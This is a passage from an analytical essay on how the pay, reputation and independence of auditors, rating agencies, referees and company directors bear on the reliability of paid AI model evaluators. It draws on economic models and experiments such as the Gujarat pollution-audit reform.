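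It also leaves out conscience. An evaluator who would sooner give up $2 million than hide a dangerous flaw will report it even if nobody could ever find out. Her reluctance to hide the flaw doesn't weaken as *p* falls, whereas the threat of exposure does.

### Consulting, product sales and bribes

Other business with the same client raises *Q*. Suppose the developer also buys $1 million of consulting a year from the evaluator's firm, and the firm makes a $300,000 profit on it. The client is now worth $5 million. At a 5% chance of exposure, the loss needed to deter silence rises from $40 million to $100 million.

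Product sales have the same effect, even when another part of the company makes the sales, as when Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools. We cannot tell from the theory whether this affects the reports of Faculty, Accenture's AI business, but it does imply that a quarrel with Anthropic could cost the group more than an evaluation fee. Free access to unreleased models can also be a client rent.

A side payment can buy a false report even without repeat business. *The Market for Liars* (McLennan and Park, 2003) models a company and an auditor who deal with each other only once. If the auditor finds the company in bad shape, the company can offer her a bribe to report that all is well. If she accepts and the company then fails, an investigation will reveal the lie and force her out of the industry. The smallest bribe that a reputable auditor will accept therefore equals the chance of being caught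 times the present value of her future fees. If that chance is 5% and those fees are worth $2 million, the smallest bribe she will accept is $100,000.

McLennan and Park note that payments for an auditor's silence are hard to identify, because a client can make them by buying consulting services. A consulting contract that follows a mild report may be a reward for silence or an ordinary purchase, and an outsider who sees only the contract can't tell which. A contract already under way gives the auditor a reason not to look too closely, whereas one that the developer offers after she has found a flaw can affect only what she reports.

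### Why a large firm has more to lose

DeAngelo argued that an auditor with many clients is harder to sway. If the auditor hides one client's problems and people find out, she may lose the others as well, so the rents from all her clients act as a "collateral bond" against cheating.

If exposure would drive away every client, *L* is the total rent from all clients, and silence is profitable when this client's share of that total is greater than *p*. With 20 equally valuable clients, each accounts for 5% of the rent, so silence is unprofitable if the chance of exposure is above 5%. With five clients, the chance has to be above 20%.

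Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so an evaluator who specialises in them can hardly have 20 such clients. A large consultancy can have thousands of clients in other industries, but those clients add to the bond only if they would leave over a hidden flaw in an AI model.

The share also depends on who makes the decision. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, studied the local offices that sign audit reports for America's largest accounting firms. Measured by client sales, the largest client of each firm made up less than 0.2% of the firm's total, but an average client made up about 8% of its local office's total. Losing a big client could mean job cuts at the office and lower pay for its partners. Reynolds and Francis cite an Australian auditing standard that suggested limiting any one client to 15% of an office's fees. By the simple condition above,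 a client at that limit can still buy silence unless the chance of exposure is greater than 15%.

A large bond mainly gives an auditor a reason to report what she finds. It gives her less reason to search hard, because laziness can pass for an honest mistake. Simunic and Stein thought DeAngelo was very vague about how a bond would make an auditor find more.

### Shopping for a lenient evaluator

A developer can get a favorable report without influencing an evaluator, by choosing a more lenient one or choosing which report to publish. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models the same practice by companies that issue investments and pay credit rating agencies to grade them by risk of default.

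In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. The agency sets a fee, examines the investment and gets an imperfect indication of its quality. It then shows the issuer the rating it proposes, and the issuer pays only if it wants that rating published. Sophisticated investors allow for the agency's conflict of interest, while trusting investors take ratings at face value. If a highly rated investment defaults, investors find out whether the agency lied. If it did, they ignore its ratings from then on.

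No issuer pays to publish a bad rating, so the agency inflates its ratings whenever the fee exceeds the chance of being caught times the future profits it would lose. This is the silence condition with the fee in place of *Q*. Trusting investors make a good rating more valuable, so the agency can charge more for it. Inflation is therefore most likely in a boom, when investors check less and failures are rarer. It is also more likely for issuers who return often or bring large deals. Bolton and colleagues find that the market is worse off with an agency that inflates its ratings than with no agency, because trusting investors buy too much of what it recommends.

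Shopping for a favorable report makes published reports less reliable even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose each evaluator has an 80% chance of finding a model's serious flaw, and their errors are independent. A developer that hires one evaluator gets a clean report on a flawed model 20% of the time. If it hires two and publishes only the more favorable report, that report is clean 36% of the time. With five evaluators, the figure is 67%.

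This is why Bolton and colleagues find that two truthful agencies can serve the market worse than one. The second agency adds information, but it also gives the issuer another chance at a good rating to show trusting investors. The result holds only if there are enough of these investors. Two truthful agencies are still better than one that inflates ratings, and they are better than one truthful agency if the issuer has to buy and publish both ratings.

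If the issuer pays up front, whatever the rating, the agency no longer has a reason to inflate it, but the issuer can still withhold a bad result unless publication is compulsory. Together, payment up front and compulsory publication improve *r*, the chance of reporting a flaw. They don't protect *d*, the chance of finding it, because an agency that has already collected its fee, like an evaluator on an unchecked flat fee, has no reason to spend money on a careful assessment. Bolton and colleagues therefore add that somebody has to oversee the agencies' methods.

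In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl applies the comparison to proposed independent verification organizations, private bodies that governments would license to check AI developers. He expects them to compete for clients by being fast and cheap and by demanding only the legal minimum. Assigning verifiers at random, as an experiment did with auditors in Gujarat, would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. Scholl points out that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their tests. His article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how often AI developers shop for lenient verifiers.

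### Paying auditors when nothing goes wrong

*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses a game with 50 AI companies and 50 auditors to argue that a government would not get better evaluation by offering auditors a bounty for every unsafe company they catch.

Auditors move first. A high-quality auditor pays for good tools and staff, and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time in the main example. A low-quality auditor saves the money and never catches one. Companies can tell which type of auditor they face, but the government can't. The companies race to bring new AI to market, and skipping safety work makes them faster but risks a disaster. Each company is always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when it faces a high-quality auditor. An unsafe company that gets caught has to slow down.

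The game has two kinds of payment. Under the kind Bova calls "adversarial", an auditor earns a bounty for each unsafe company she catches. Under the "vigilant" kind, every auditor receives a payment, but the government takes it back if she fails to catch unsafe behaviour. The table gives an auditor's average profit when high quality costs 1 unit more than low quality and both payments are 1.2 units.

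| How companies behave | Bounty: high quality | Bounty: low quality | Vigilant payment: high quality | Vigilant payment: low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only with a high-quality auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row contains the main argument. Companies behave well in front of a good auditor, so she catches nobody and earns no bounties. She then gives up on quality, and the companies go back to being unsafe. The vigilant payment rewards her for deterring them, because she keeps it when nothing goes wrong.

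The game is evolutionary, so players copy others who are doing better and occasionally try something new, rather than working out the best strategy in advance. Bova finds that behaviour under bounties is much the same as without any scheme. With the vigilant payment, many auditors become high-quality in the cases that matter most, where companies would behave unsafely but society would prefer them not to. Some auditors don't, partly because a careless auditor earns more than a careful one once all companies are safe (see the first row of the table). Auditing standards then fall, and unsafe behaviour can return.

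These results depend on generous assumptions: companies can see an auditor's quality before they decide how to behave, and the government can force every company to use an auditor and always discovers an auditor's failures. If the government discovered only one failure in 20, a careless auditor would keep the payment 95% of the time, so the payment would have to be more than 20 times the extra cost of good work, instead of just more than that cost. The benefits are also weaker with 10 AI companies than with 50, and fewer than 10 companies make the most advanced AI.

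An auditor in the game also never hides what she finds, so the game is a theory of investment in finding flaws. A payment that the government can take back adds to *L*, but not by much when exposure is unlikely. At a 5% chance of exposure, a $1 million payment makes silence only $50,000 less attractive, while the client in the earlier example is worth $2 million.

Bova doesn't extend the conclusion to ordinary bug bounties. A company that runs its own programme wants to fix the problems people find, and usually isn't penalised for them. The conclusion does apply if a regulator starts to punish companies based on bounty results.

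### When reputation keeps paid evaluators honest

A developer that pays for a report usually wants other people to believe it. If the evaluator is known for hiding flaws, the report is worthless to a developer with a sound model, because a developer with a dangerous model would get one that looks the same. Developers with sound models should therefore pay more for a strict evaluator, which gives the evaluator a reason to stay strict. In *Auditing the Auditors*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas article, Gunther and Moore (2002) write that market forces have a successful record of disciplining ineffective auditors.

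Reynolds and Francis offer some of the best evidence for this view. They studied 2,439 American companies that were losing money or cash in 1996. Auditors warned that 224 of these might not survive the next year. The clients that mattered most to a local office were more likely to receive a warning, whereas they should have been less likely to receive one if fear of losing fees drove the auditors. In a broader sample, the most important clients also had less freedom to adjust their reported earnings. Reynolds and Francis conclude that big clients make auditors more careful, because mistakes with them bring larger lawsuits and more publicity. They assume that auditors treated small clients objectively, and they did not examine consulting fees. Their data also predate Enron's collapse in 2001, after which clients abandoned its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

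McLennan and Park show when reputation can keep auditors honest. In their model, reputable auditors charge higher fees and refuse bribes, while disreputable ones accept them. Companies that expect a good result choose the reputable auditors. This arrangement survives only if newcomers can't easily join the reputable group. As the group grows, its fees eventually fall, and so does the amount each member would lose by lying, so beyond a certain size the group can't stay honest. For example, if competition cuts the value of an auditor's future fees from $2 million to $1 million, the smallest bribe she will accept at a 5% risk of being caught falls from $100,000 to $50,000.

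Policymakers want many more AI evaluators. New entrants would make evaluation cheaper and add capacity, but they could also reduce the profits that make honesty worthwhile. McLennan and Park find, however, that measures to strengthen auditors' independence allow the group of honest auditors to grow larger before it breaks down.

Customers also have to care whether an evaluator is strict. Scholl suspects that some AI buyers would take a lenient evaluator as a sign that the developer was concentrating on useful features, since much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

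The threat of punishment has to be believable too. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warned that losing another large accounting firm would further reduce big companies' choice of auditor. Governments therefore have a reason to keep a guilty firm in business, and according to Scholl they have deliberately done so. He cites the $745,000 fine for the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. At a 5% chance of exposure, that fine adds about $37,000 to the expected cost of staying silent. The same problem could arise in AI if only two or three evaluators can test the most advanced models.

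### Slow and disputed discovery of AI harms

Reputation works through *p* and *L*, and both are smaller when harms surface slowly or people disagree about their cause. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can tell after a default whether the agency lied, though they admit this is difficult in practice. McLennan and Park assume that an investigation follows every business failure and reveals the truth. A default or bankruptcy is at least a visible event with a date. Many AI harms would have no such event, for example if a model gradually made fraud easier or gave bad advice to millions of people.

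A future loss deters less the later it comes. If exposure comes ten years later, the loss needed to deter silence about the $2 million client rises from $40 million to about $104 million at a 10% discount rate. Scholl argues that rating agencies behaved as they did before the 2008 financial crisis partly because any penalty was about a decade away. The person who kept quiet may also have changed jobs by then, perhaps to work for the developer.

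Disputes reduce the chance of exposure at every step. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hidden flaw causes harm that people notice, a 40% chance that investigators then trace the harm to a flaw the model already had when the evaluator tested it, and a 25% chance that they can then prove she knew about it. The overall chance of exposure is 50% × 40% × 25%, or 5%. Proving that she knew is especially difficult because an honest evaluator could have missed the same flaw.

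A second evaluator who tests the same model and publishes independently could find the flaw within weeks. That would shorten the delay and show that the flaw was there during the first evaluation, but not that the first evaluator had found it. The first evaluator's test records could show that she had, if someone other than her and the developer kept a copy.

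## Experiments that changed how overseers were paid or chosen

Economists have tested parts of this theory by changing the terms of real jobs. Three relevant experiments involved pollution auditors in India, academic reviewers for a journal, and online typists. Each experiment assigned the terms at random, so later differences between the groups most likely come from the terms rather than the people. None involved evaluators of AI systems.

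### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. No firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off an auditor who files a false report. Despite these rules, the regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review. Plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, but the visits and laboratory tests at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

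Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help in 2009 and 2010. They studied 473 plants, all those in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit. The usual system continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- A lottery chose the auditor, and the plant had to accept the result.
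- The auditor's fee came from a central pool instead of the plant. It was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

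Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took surprise readings at some of the plants under the usual system. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with plants' actual emissions in both groups. The table combines all the pollutants measured, and its percentages are approximate.

| System | Auditors' readings within the legal limit | Repeat readings within the legal limit | Difference |
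|---|---|---|---|
| Usual (plant hires auditor) | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some plants in both groups filed no audit, and adjusting for this lowered the estimated improvement from 23 percentage points to 19.

Auditors under the usual system tended to report figures just below the limit, which would satisfy the regulator without looking suspiciously good. For airborne dust, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The reform cut the auditors' share to 39%. Only 14% of the colleges' readings at the reformed plants fell in that range, so some auditors were evidently still making numbers up.

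In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a reformed plant than at a plant that had hired it, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors. Firm-by-firm comparisons with the colleges' readings show a difference in the same direction, but are too imprecise to rule out chance.

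An auditor who reports a false reading may have measured the pollution and hidden the result, or may never have taken the sample. The researchers could not tell which had happened, although the low price of audits suggests that skipped samples were common. The second-year pay formula penalised any gap between an auditor's reading and the repeat reading, whether laziness or dishonesty had caused it.

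Surveyors also found less pollution at the reformed plants about six months after the last audits, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, that would be a difference of about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit is 30, and the average plant was far above it. The fall was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

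The way the regulator punished plants probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit, so only the worst polluters had much to fear from an accurate report. The average also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

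### Pay was one part of a package

There were too few plants to test each change separately, so the experiment can't show how much higher pay contributed or whether it would have worked alone. The auditors' costs suggest that it would not.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old price. An auditor who accepted the new fee but kept inventing readings would have been 26,000 rupees better off than one who took the samples. The researchers therefore expect that, without checks, auditors would have kept any increase or passed it back to their clients. The effort model makes the same prediction for an unchecked flat fee.

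The higher fee may still have been necessary, because few auditors would do 40,000 rupees' worth of work for 24,000. It may also have made auditors fear the checks more, because they had more to lose if the regulator struck them off. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

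The evidence for accuracy pay is better, though it comes from timing and not from the lottery. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, exactly when accuracy pay began, and did not jump at the other plants. But auditors were already reporting more pollution at the reformed plants in the first year, when they were all paid the same. The best-paid auditors also earned only 17,500 rupees more than the worst-paid, which is less than the average cost of doing the work. That alone would not have persuaded an auditor who wasn't taking samples to start, so the fear of losing certification or a place in the scheme presumably mattered as well.

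The repeat readings seem to have had their own effect on accuracy. Late in the second year, audit firms with a recently checked reading became more accurate at plants under the usual system, where they had previously had no reason to expect checks. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

The researchers never varied random assignment separately, so the case for it rests on reasoning. If plants could still choose, an auditor known for leniency would keep winning work, and occasional checks would be a weak deterrent. Random assignment removes the client rent, which is the auditor's gain from keeping a client, because the plant can't dismiss her for an honest report or reward a lenient one with next year's contract. The plant can still offer her a bribe, but checks raise the amount she will demand.

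### Repeat checks and random assignment in AI testing

Repeat readings worked in Gujarat because two competent teams that sample the same pipe with the same equipment should get similar results. Some AI tests can be checked the same way. If an evaluator reports how often a model answered a fixed list of dangerous questions, a second team can ask the same version of the model the same questions.

An open-ended search for flaws is much harder to check by repetition. Suppose half of all evaluators are careful and find a serious flaw 80% of the time, and the other half are careless and find it 40% of the time. If a second team finds a serious flaw that the first evaluator missed, there is still a one-in-four chance that the first evaluator was careful, so docking her pay would sometimes punish bad luck. The Gujarat formula reduced this problem by averaging across nine pollutants and an auditor's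 checked visits. An AI evaluator who carries out three or four large assessments a year gives the payer far less to average.

The payer could check an evaluator's work by hiding a known weakness in the version of the model she receives. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical scheme by the economist David Rahman, in which the payer secretly changes something and sees whether the agent reports it. Gersbach and colleagues also propose planting bugs, but theirs work by advertising a prize. With a hidden flaw, a miss is easier to interpret because the payer knows that the flaw is there and roughly how hard it is to find. The developer would have to cooperate, and the evaluator would need to be told afterwards so that her report didn't present the planted flaw as a real one.

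Random assignment needs a pool of evaluators who can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more auditors volunteered for the new scheme than it could use. Only a few organisations can test the most advanced AI models, and some of them specialise. A lottery that sent a biology question to a group that specialises in testing for deception would make the evaluator more independent but less likely to find anything. If only three or four evaluators were qualified, each would also soon be assigned to the same developer again.

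Frequent reassignment has another drawback when an overseer must first learn how the client works. For this reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors might need assignments of more than a year. The same is probably true of embedded evaluators, who may spend weeks learning a developer's internal systems.

The experiment also relied on legal powers. Plants could not refuse the auditor assigned to them, and the regulator could close a plant that filed no audit. Even so, about 30% of the plants in each group did not file one in the first year. An AI developer that takes part voluntarily can drop an evaluator it doesn't like. If nobody can penalise it for a bad report, it also has less reason than a Gujarat plant to fix the problems the report describes.

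Two years may also be too short to show how such a system changes over time. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the colleges could have begun to collude with the auditors. Collusion would be a greater risk with AI evaluators, because the people qualified to check an evaluator's work are mostly her competitors, former colleagues or future employers. But the Gujarat reform was cheap. The researchers put its total cost, including the plants' spending on pollution control, at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, though they say that both figures depend on strong assumptions.

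### Deadlines, cash and publicity for referees

Academic journals ask outside experts, called referees, to judge whether a paper deserves publication. Most referees do this alongside a main job, and the editor can't see how carefully they read. A professor who spends a few days testing an AI model is in a similar position.

Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014), in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, randomly assigned 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to four groups. One group had six weeks to submit a report and another had four. Referees in the third group also had four weeks and earned $100 for meeting the deadline. The journal told the fourth group that it would publish how long each referee took.

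The shorter deadline alone made referees considerably faster, and the cash made them faster still, especially in the last week before the report was due. Publicity had a smaller effect. It worked best on tenured professors, who responded less to deadlines and cash than other referees.

$100 is small compared with what senior economists can earn elsewhere, so their weak response to cash fits the effort model. Their response to publicity is harder to reconcile with Holmstrom's account of careers, in which established people gain the least from one more good result. Perhaps the embarrassment of appearing on a public list of slow referees doesn't fade with seniority as career incentives do. If so, publicity could be useful in AI evaluation, where the most sought-after experts are expensive to motivate with money.

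Chetty and colleagues also found no sign that paying referees made them less willing to help once the payments ended. Referees who had been paid were then no slower than those who had only had the four-week deadline. The changes had little or no effect on how many people agreed to review, on the quality of their reports or on how quickly they reviewed for other journals. This slightly eases Holmstrom and Milgrom's concern that rewarding one task can draw attention away from others.

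An editor who knows the field can often recognise a superficial referee report, whereas the reader of an AI evaluation that found no problems usually can't tell whether it was thorough. The journal rewarded punctuality, so the experiment doesn't show whether paying referees makes them read more carefully. It also doesn't show that AI evaluators can work to shorter deadlines without harm. A referee typically needs hours or days for a job that is due in weeks, so a shorter deadline probably cuts the time a paper spends waiting. SecureBio, by contrast, lost a day of working time with Astra.

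The publicity result suggests a cheap experiment: publish each AI evaluator's record and see whether effort changes. The choice of what to publish would matter a great deal, because a public count of hours might encourage evaluators to work long hours with little thought. The number of planted flaws each evaluator found would be closer to what readers need to know.

### Fixed wages against pay by result

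If workers on a fixed wage produce less than freelancers, the cause may be moral hazard or adverse selection, and an employer who sees only the output can't tell which.

Herbst (2026), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, separated the effect of pay on effort from its effect on who accepts a contract. The experiment recruited 3,030 people on Prolific, an online marketplace for short jobs, to copy out sentences for five minutes, a task similar to the work clients commission to produce AI training data. Everyone received $1 for taking the job, and 302 people also earned three cents for each correct sentence. The rest could choose between that rate and a fixed payment, which Herbst varied at random from the equivalent of $1.20 an hour to $21 an hour. After choosing but before starting to type, some of those who had accepted a low fixed payment got a surprise raise to $21 an hour.

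A lottery decided how generous each person's fixed offer was, so the groups had equally good typists on average. More people took the fixed payment in groups with generous offers, so if those groups had lower total output, the fixed payment must have reduced effort. To measure selection, Herbst could compare people who all typed for $21 an hour but had originally agreed to different amounts. They faced the same incentives, so any difference in output reflects differences between the people who accepted each offer.

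He found that working for a fixed payment reduced output by about 9%, with a margin of error of roughly six percentage points, and that selection also had a substantial effect. To measure selection, he compared people who were all typing for $21, valuing their output at three cents a sentence. Those who had accepted $3 an hour or less produced $4.62 worth of sentences an hour, those who had accepted between $3.60 and $9.60 produced $6.04, and those who had accepted $10.80 or more produced $6.56.

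The higher fixed wage attracted better typists, but the surprise raise had no detectable effect on output, as the effort model predicts for a flat fee. A payer who raises the day rate for AI evaluators may therefore get better applicants, but should not expect more effort from those already working.

Background information did little to identify the better typists in advance. Selection was nearly as strong after Herbst controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, employment and the number of jobs each person had completed on the platform. This supports testing candidates on a short trial instead of relying on their records, though a typing test is much easier to design than a red-teaming test.

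The estimates also suggest that, among people who needed a high offer to give up pay by result, the most reluctant reduced their effort the most once they were on a fixed wage. Person B in the effort model fits this pattern because of his high outside earnings, but Herbst suggests instead that people who tolerate uncertain earnings may also worry less about a poor review.

Adverse selection shrank the market for fixed wages but did not eliminate it. Herbst calculates that 55% of workers would accept a fixed wage below the value of what they would produce, but that employers who couldn't tell workers apart could profitably hire only 49% at a fixed wage, because a wage that attracts good typists also attracts less productive ones.

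Herbst limits these estimates to data-entry workers, and the 9% loss is probably too low for unsupervised red-teaming. Clients on Prolific receive the finished sentences and can reject careless work, which damages the worker's rating, so even people on a fixed payment had to keep up some standard. A client who receives an AI report that found no problems has nothing comparable to reject. In Gujarat, where the work was costly and almost nobody checked it, many auditors apparently skipped the measurements.

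The selection effect could be weaker for red-teamers, however. A fast typist can count on earning more from pay by result, because there is always another sentence to copy. A skilled red-teamer may search for a month and find nothing because the model has no serious flaw of the kind she is looking for. If she needs a steady income, she has a good reason to prefer a fixed fee, so her choice is weaker evidence of her ability or willingness to work.

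## Records of part-time directors, inspectors, accountants and rating analysts

Observational studies have followed distinguished experts who oversee a company part-time over several years, which the experiments in Gujarat, at the economics journal and on Prolific did not. These studies did not randomly assign the terms people worked under, so something other than the terms may explain each result. But they cover thousands of experienced people with reputations and real money at stake.

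The independent director is probably the closest match for a well-known expert who tests AI models alongside a main job. She sits on a company's board and supervises the chief executive on the shareholders' behalf, but she doesn't work for the company or do business with it. The work can take 250 hours a year or more, according to an American Bar Association guide. Many directors also run another company or sit on other boards, and shareholders can't see how carefully they read the papers before a meeting.

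### Which board gets a director's time

*Independent director incentives* (Masulis and Mobbs, 2013) examines how directors who sit on several boards divide their effort. It uses records of 17,525 independent directors at large American companies from 1997 to 2006. It ranks each director's seats by the company's stock-market value, because a seat at a bigger company brings more prestige and a better chance of further seats. It measures effort by attendance, because American companies must name any director who misses more than a quarter of the year's meetings.

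Only about 2% of directors miss that many meetings. Among directors with several seats, the figure was 2.1% at their most valuable company and 3.1% at their least valuable. After adjusting for company size, board size, age and other differences, Masulis and Mobbs put the chance of serious absence at 1.6% for a higher-ranked seat and 2.5% for a lower-ranked one. The pattern remained when they compared the same director's records at different companies, so it isn't explained by diligent people getting the best seats. After they accounted for ranking, the number of seats a director held did not reliably predict absence.

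Fewer than one director in 100 accounts for the difference, but missing a quarter of the meetings is an extreme form of neglect. Nobody knows how many directors attend but only skim the papers.

A seat's rank can also change without anything happening at that company. If a director sits on the boards of companies A and B, and B loses much of its value, A becomes her more prestigious seat. Masulis and Mobbs found 319 cases of this kind and compared each director with her colleagues on A's board, before and after the change. The directors' serious absences fell relative to their colleagues'. The result was stronger in the 81 cases where A's own value had not risen.

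This is the paper's best evidence that prestige causes effort. In the stricter sample, however, the directors whose ranking changed had been missing more meetings than their colleagues before the change, so part of the improvement may be a return to normal after a bad year.

Directors were also more likely to leave their lower-ranked boards when the company's shares did badly. The chance that a director left such a board within a year rose from 10.5% to 13.1% when the company's share performance dropped from the top quarter to the bottom quarter. The chance of leaving a higher-ranked board did not change significantly. An overseer who is free to leave may therefore do so just when the company most needs watching, unless she would be embarrassed to give up the post.

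The extra effort may improve oversight. Masulis and Mobbs found that a fall from the top to the bottom quarter of share-price performance raised a chief executive's risk of dismissal by 126% on boards with an average share of directors who ranked the seat highly, and by 97% on boards with none. Boards with more of these directors dismissed chief executives less often overall, which could mean either that they had chosen better ones or that they were too comfortable, but the stronger response to poor performance fits closer supervision better than comfort.

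Their estimates for company performance are harder to believe. On a board of nine, one more director who ranks the seat highly is associated with a return on assets about two percentage points higher. One person's extra attention seems unlikely to do that much, so prestigious companies probably differ from others in ways the adjustments miss. In the test based on changes in rank, companies gained 8.9% in value relative to similar companies, but the gain in profitability was no longer statistically significant after the full set of adjustments. A follow-up, *Independent Director Reputation Incentives* (2013), links the same high rankings to fewer board decisions that hurt shareholders and more that benefit them.

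If AI evaluators behave in the same way, an evaluator with several clients will take the most care with the best-known developer, and a smaller company with an equally dangerous model will get whatever time she has left. A professor who advises a developer but whose reputation depends more on her university post is like a director on a low-ranked board.

### Small fees for turning up

Many companies used to pay directors a fee for each meeting they attended. Adams and Ferreira (2008), in *Do directors perform for pay?*, followed directors of listed companies from 1996 to 2003 and found fewer attendance problems where fees were higher. They call this finding surprising because the fees, which averaged roughly $1,000, are such a small part of a typical director's wealth.

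Directors' response to meeting fees is less surprising in the effort model, where a director weighs the fee against what she could earn in the same hours. Someone who earns $400 an hour gives up $1,200 by attending a three-hour meeting, so a $1,000 fee covers most of her lost income however rich she is. The same explanation fits the journal referees who sped up for $100, if the payment only had to get them to do a few hours of work sooner.

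In *Regulatory Pressure and Bank Directors' Incentives to Attend Board Meetings* (2008), the same two economists examined 35 large American bank holding companies from 1986 to 1999. Their results suggest that raising directors' fee by $1,000 a meeting, which would almost double it, could cut the likelihood of an attendance problem by about half.

Even so, the higher fee would be an expensive way to improve attendance. These boards met about eight times a year, so it would cost up to $833,000 a year for 100 directors. Companies named about 9 in 100 directors for poor attendance. If the fee halved that number, the banks would pay roughly $175,000 for each director who was no longer named, and most of the money would go to people who already attended. The calculation leaves out any improvement among directors whose attendance was mediocre but not poor enough to be named.

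Regulators tell bank directors that attendance is a basic duty, and can fine them, freeze their assets or remove them from office. Yet 9.4% of the bank directors had attendance problems in a given year, compared with 3.1% in Adams and Ferreira's sample of mostly non-financial companies. Those with poor records were no more likely than others to leave the board. The gap may be partly due to the banks' lower pay or the earlier period, and attendance might have been even worse without the regulators. But regulators seldom impose these severe penalties for ordinary neglect, and the threat of them evidently didn't prevent a good deal of it.

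The main difficulty with both studies is that companies choose their own fees. A board that cares about attendance may pay for it and also press its members to attend, and the pressure, rather than the fee, may raise attendance. Adams and Ferreira report that their results for the larger group of companies hold after they adjust for selection and unobserved factors, but no adjustment can show what directors did in the meetings. A fee for attendance rewards the part of the job that is easy to count, and Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect it not to improve the rest.

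Most companies have since dropped meeting fees. *Boards Strike Meeting Fees Amid Rising Workloads*, by the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer, reports that only 10% of 1,400 companies still pay them and that many have moved the money into annual retainers. In terms of the effort model, these companies have replaced a small payment for attendance, which is observable, with a larger flat fee.

### Too many busy people on one board

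One overstretched director may not hurt a company much, since others can do the work. Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, therefore looked at whole boards. They called an outside director busy if she held three or more board seats, and a board busy if at least half of its outside directors were busy. About a fifth of the boards in their sample of 508 large industrial companies between 1989 and 1995 were busy.

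Companies with busy boards had a ratio of market value to book value about 0.04 lower, the same drop that earlier research attributes to adding a ninth director to a board of eight. Their return on assets was 0.24 percentage points lower, which Fich and Shivdasani describe as not particularly large. Supervision differed more clearly. Boards dominated by outsiders usually become more likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor results, but when most of the outsiders were busy, poor results had no detectable effect on the likelihood of dismissal.

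Share prices fit the same pattern, tending to rise when a busy director announced her departure and to fall at a director's existing companies when a new seat elsewhere made her busy. When Elaine Chao, one of America's busiest directors, was about to leave six boards to become labor secretary, shares in all six companies rose, by an average of 3.8% more than the market would predict. But investors may have been pleased to have someone friendly to their companies in the cabinet.

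An earlier study by Ferris, Jagannathan and Pritchard (2003) found no relation between directors' other board seats and company value. Fich and Shivdasani reproduced that result using the same measure, the average number of seats per director. They argue that this average is misleading and give examples from 1993.

| Company | Seats held by each outside director | Average | Share with three or more seats |
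|---|---|---|---|
| MGM Grand | 8, 2, 1 | 3.7 | 33% |
| Clorox | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 2.7 | 50% |

MGM Grand's directors held more seats on average because one man had eight, but Clorox had the busier board by Fich and Shivdasani's definition. Their point about averages is reasonable, but it makes their finding depend on the cutoff for a busy director, and they admit that three seats is a somewhat arbitrary choice. An AI evaluation team's average workload can mislead in the same way if the one person who understands the biology tests is also working for four other clients.

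Struggling companies might also recruit famous, busy directors to rescue them, in which case poor performance would cause busy boards. Fich and Shivdasani checked 2,314 appointments and found that a company's recent share performance did not predict whether it appointed a busy director. *Busy Directors and Firm Performance* (Hauser, 2018) provides stronger evidence from mergers. A takeover may eliminate the target's whole board, so its directors lose a seat for reasons unrelated to the other companies they serve. Those other companies then became more profitable, and their market value rose relative to book value.

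More recent research has tracked directors' attention from year to year. Wang and Verwijmeren found that directors spend less time and energy monitoring a company when their other boards distract them. Masulis and Zhang (2019) report in *How Valuable Are Independent Directors?* that about 20% of independent directors are significantly distracted in a typical year. Distracted directors attend fewer meetings and resign more often, and their companies perform worse, especially when they hold key monitoring roles.

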